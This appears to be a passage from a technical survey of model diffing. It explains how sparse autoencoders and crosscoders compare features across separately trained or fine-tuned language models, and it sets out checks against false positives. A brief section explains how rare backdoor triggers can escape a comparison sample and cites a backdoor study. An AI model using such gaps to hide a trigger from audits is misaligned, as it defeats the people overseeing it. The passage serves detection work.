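Even with a perfectly reproducible dictionary, two models can differ because their own training started from different random numbers. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five copies of GPT-2 that differed in this way. It correlated the activations of every pair of neurons over 100 million tokens and found that only 1–5% of neurons were consistently active on the same inputs across copies. Almost every neuron in a retrained model would therefore look new in a neuron-by-neuron comparison.

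The few neurons that did recur seem to matter. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that removing them significantly increased prediction loss, and that more than 80% of them persisted from one stage of training to the next.

Most of the mismatch between copies may come from differences in their coordinates. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, studied nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70M. An SAE trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than guessing their average would. McCann then used a single batch of text to find the rotation that best aligned the two copies. After the rotation, the fraction of variance the SAE explained in the second copy was within 0.025 of the fraction it explained in the first.

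This is a strong argument for fitting a map before comparing directions in separately trained models. It doesn't show that every feature carried over, especially the rare ones. McCann's other measurements are puzzling. Before any rotation, the SAEs' decoder directions already matched across copies with an average cosine above 0.9, which shouldn't happen if the copies' coordinates differ by a random rotation. The SAEs may have started from the same random directions and moved little during training, in which case the high cosines reflect that shared start rather than similarity between the models.

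Copies can also reach similar results by different steps. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) followed four copies of a small model and found very similar large-scale structure, but one part of that structure developed differently in two of them. A stage found by comparing checkpoints from one training run may therefore be particular to that run.

### How the comparison text hides or creates differences

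A feature that is never active on the comparison text can't appear in the results. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe an imaginary feature that responds only to Socrates and Los Angeles and is active on about 0.01% of tokens. If such tokens are scattered independently, a sample of n tokens will miss a feature that is active on a share f of them with probability

(1 − f)ⁿ ≈ e^(−fn)

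For this feature and a sample of 10,000 tokens, the probability is about 37%. A backdoor trigger could be far rarer. A phrase that occurs once in a billion tokens has about a 67% chance of being absent from a sample of 400 million tokens, the number used to train the open crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B. The chance of absence is higher in real text, because mentions of a subject tend to cluster in a few documents.

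Leaving out chat formatting can also hide features. In that open crosscoder, which was trained without Gemma's turn markers, 1.6% of features were chat-only, compared with 4.3% in the L1 crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained with the markers. The open crosscoder's smaller dictionary may explain part of the difference.

The text used to train a dictionary also affects which features it learns. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs for the same embedding models on five collections of text, and only 26–59% of the directions matched between any two collections. Some of the mismatch may be ordinary seed variation, but it is still a reason to train both models' dictionaries on the same text.

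Two models can respond differently to the same text because only one of them was trained on it. Suppose the successor's training data included a year of news that the predecessor's did not. On an article from that year, the successor may recognise names and predict whole phrases that are unfamiliar to the predecessor. Features for those names would then seem to exist only in the successor, even if both models recall names in the same way. A researcher might mistake the new facts the successor has learned for a new mechanism.

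A researcher can test for this by repeating the comparison on text written after both models' training data ended. When the models themselves generate the text, each should supply an equal share. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, each model answered half of the 200,000 prompts, and both models then processed all the answers. This prevents one model's style from dominating the sample, although each model still assigns higher probability to its own answers.

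### Why most flags can be wrong

A method can have a low error rate and still produce a list consisting mostly of errors, because truly new features may be rare. The following numbers are hypothetical. Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 features, of which 100 are truly new in the successor. The method catches 90% of the new features and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

| | Truly new | Not new | Total |
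|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the method | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Also flagged by an independent check with the same error rates | 81 | 25 | 106 |

Only 15% of the 585 flagged features are truly new. Catching all 100 new features would raise that share to 17%, while reducing the rate of false flags from 5% to 1% would raise it to 48%.

A second check raises the share to 76%, but only if its errors are independent of the first method's. Two L1 crosscoders could make the same error about a concept that is faint in the predecessor, so agreement between them would raise the share less.

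Real methods can do worse than this example. Minder and colleagues also tested models fine-tuned for particular domains. In the worst case, a model fine-tuned for reasoning, they found that 98.3% of the features an L1 crosscoder identified as domain-specific were false positives.

### A full comparison, in order

The six checks below are ordered from those that apply to a whole list of features to those that take the most work per feature. No feature in the studies discussed here went through all six.

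| Check | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| 1. Repeat the comparison on a null pair | The method finds this many differences between any two such models |
| 2. Retrain the dictionary with several seeds | The feature is an accident of one dictionary |
| 3. Use held-out text | The feature was a lucky pick from thousands |
| 4. Search the predecessor with a probe or map | The predecessor has the feature in different coordinates |
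| 5. Steer both models | The feature has no effect, or the predecessor can already use it |
| 6. Trace the computation | Another part of the model produces the behaviour |

**Null comparison.** The right null pair depends on the claim. *Delta-Crosscoder* used identical copies, which can reveal only faults in the method. For a fine-tuned successor, a better control is a sibling fine-tuned on similar data without the behaviour of interest, as in Petrowitsch and colleagues' backdoor study. For separately trained releases, the natural control is two models trained identically except for the random seed. None of the crosscoder studies discussed here used such a pair, although small models such as Pythia-70M have already been trained with several seeds.

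In the hypothetical example, a null comparison would flag about 500 features. The reviewer could infer that the original 585 flags include roughly 85 more than expected by chance, but couldn't tell which ones. A single null run may also be misleading. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) turned off a random set of attention heads in Pythia 1B as a control and recorded a score of 36%, while eight other random sets averaged 8%. The paper recommends using at least five seeds when a control has a large or unexpected effect.

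Bayazit and colleagues trained each of their crosscoders with three seeds. Their averages show that the crosscoders fit consistently across seeds, but not whether the same features recurred. Jiralerspong and Bricken tracked individual features across five runs, and only one of their ten political features appeared in every run.

Features can get plausible labels even when the model has learned nothing, and checking whether they recur can catch this. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic labelling still gave some features high scores, but very few of them recurred.

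If there isn't enough compute for several runs, a single run gives some indication of which features would recur. Lim and colleagues predicted this from six simple statistics, including how often a feature was active and how close its nearest neighbours were in the dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their method ranked the stable one higher about 87% of the time. Features with close neighbours were more likely to recur, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They tested ordinary SAEs, so the method would need checking on crosscoders.

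**Held-out text.** A reviewer who searches thousands of features will find some that fit an idea by chance. To avoid reusing evidence, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) divides its data into three parts: 60% for training SAEs, 20% for interpreting their features and 20% for testing what the features do. Model diffing could use the same division, with both models run on all three parts.

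**Searching the predecessor.** A researcher can test whether the predecessor has a linear counterpart of the feature by using a linear probe, as Ge and colleagues did on checkpoints. Latent Scaling is narrower because it searches only along the successor's own direction. The researcher should try the probe on several layers, because the predecessor may form the feature in an earlier or later layer.

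A failed search is harder to interpret because the probe may miss a rare feature that the model does have. A feature active on 0.01% of tokens has only about 100 positive examples in a million tokens, and the probe may have thousands of weights to fit. Before concluding that the feature is absent, a researcher should confirm that the same probe can find equally rare features that both models are known to have.

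If the search uses a map between whole models, the map needs its own test. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* first accepted a map if it predicted activations well or if the two models had a high CKA score. These criteria accepted 12 of 20 deliberately wrong results, partly because CKA doesn't depend on the map. The paper then changed one model's activations, translated the change through the map and checked whether it affected the other model's output similarly. This test accepted all four genuine maps and rejected every wrong one.

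*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tested how well a feature's correlation with a token predicts its effect. The paper selected SAE features that were much more active than usual before a particular next token. Removing a feature specifically harmed the prediction of its token in only 45% of the cases the paper could evaluate, compared with 0.5% for control features with similar activity. The correlation was therefore useful evidence of an effect, but it was not enough to establish one.

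Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain how correlation can mislead. Suppose two numbers in an activation vector are always equal, but the later layers use only the second. A probe on the first number will predict the output perfectly, yet changing that number will do nothing. The gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each number, avoids this mistake. For an output F and a small change Δ,

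F(h + Δ) − F(h) ≈ Δ · ∇F(h)

Guo and colleagues compared predictions from gradients and probes on four models. Among cases where removing a single feature changed the output, gradients correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 91–97% of the time, compared with 17–35% for probes. The probes did worse than guessing partly because they used only the last token. Many features were active only on earlier tokens, so the probes predicted no change, which counted as wrong.

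The scores used in model diffing, such as the relative decoder norm or the growth in a feature's average strength, also leave out the model's sensitivity. Guo and colleagues didn't test those scores, but their results suggest that the highest-ranked feature may not have the largest effect. Gradients could provide a better shortlist of features to steer, but they can't replace steering, because the gradient approximation broke down for most features at five times their highest observed strength.

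*Delta-Crosscoder* steered both the base and fine-tuned models with the three highest-ranked non-shared features from each comparison. If steering along a direction works in both models, the predecessor could already respond to it. If it works only in the successor, the direction may be new, or the later layers may have learned to use one the predecessor already had, as Ward and colleagues found with backtracking.

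To distinguish those possibilities, a researcher has to find what activates the feature and which later components respond to it, then compare those paths with the same ones in the predecessor. Gupta and colleagues came close to this by swapping attention patterns between checkpoints, which changed how strongly the models followed misleading cues.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a circuit identified from one version of a task often failed to explain the same model's behaviour on another version. If a researcher traces the predecessor on one wording and the successor on another, the circuits may therefore differ even when the models do not. Researchers need to trace both models on the same set of varied prompts.
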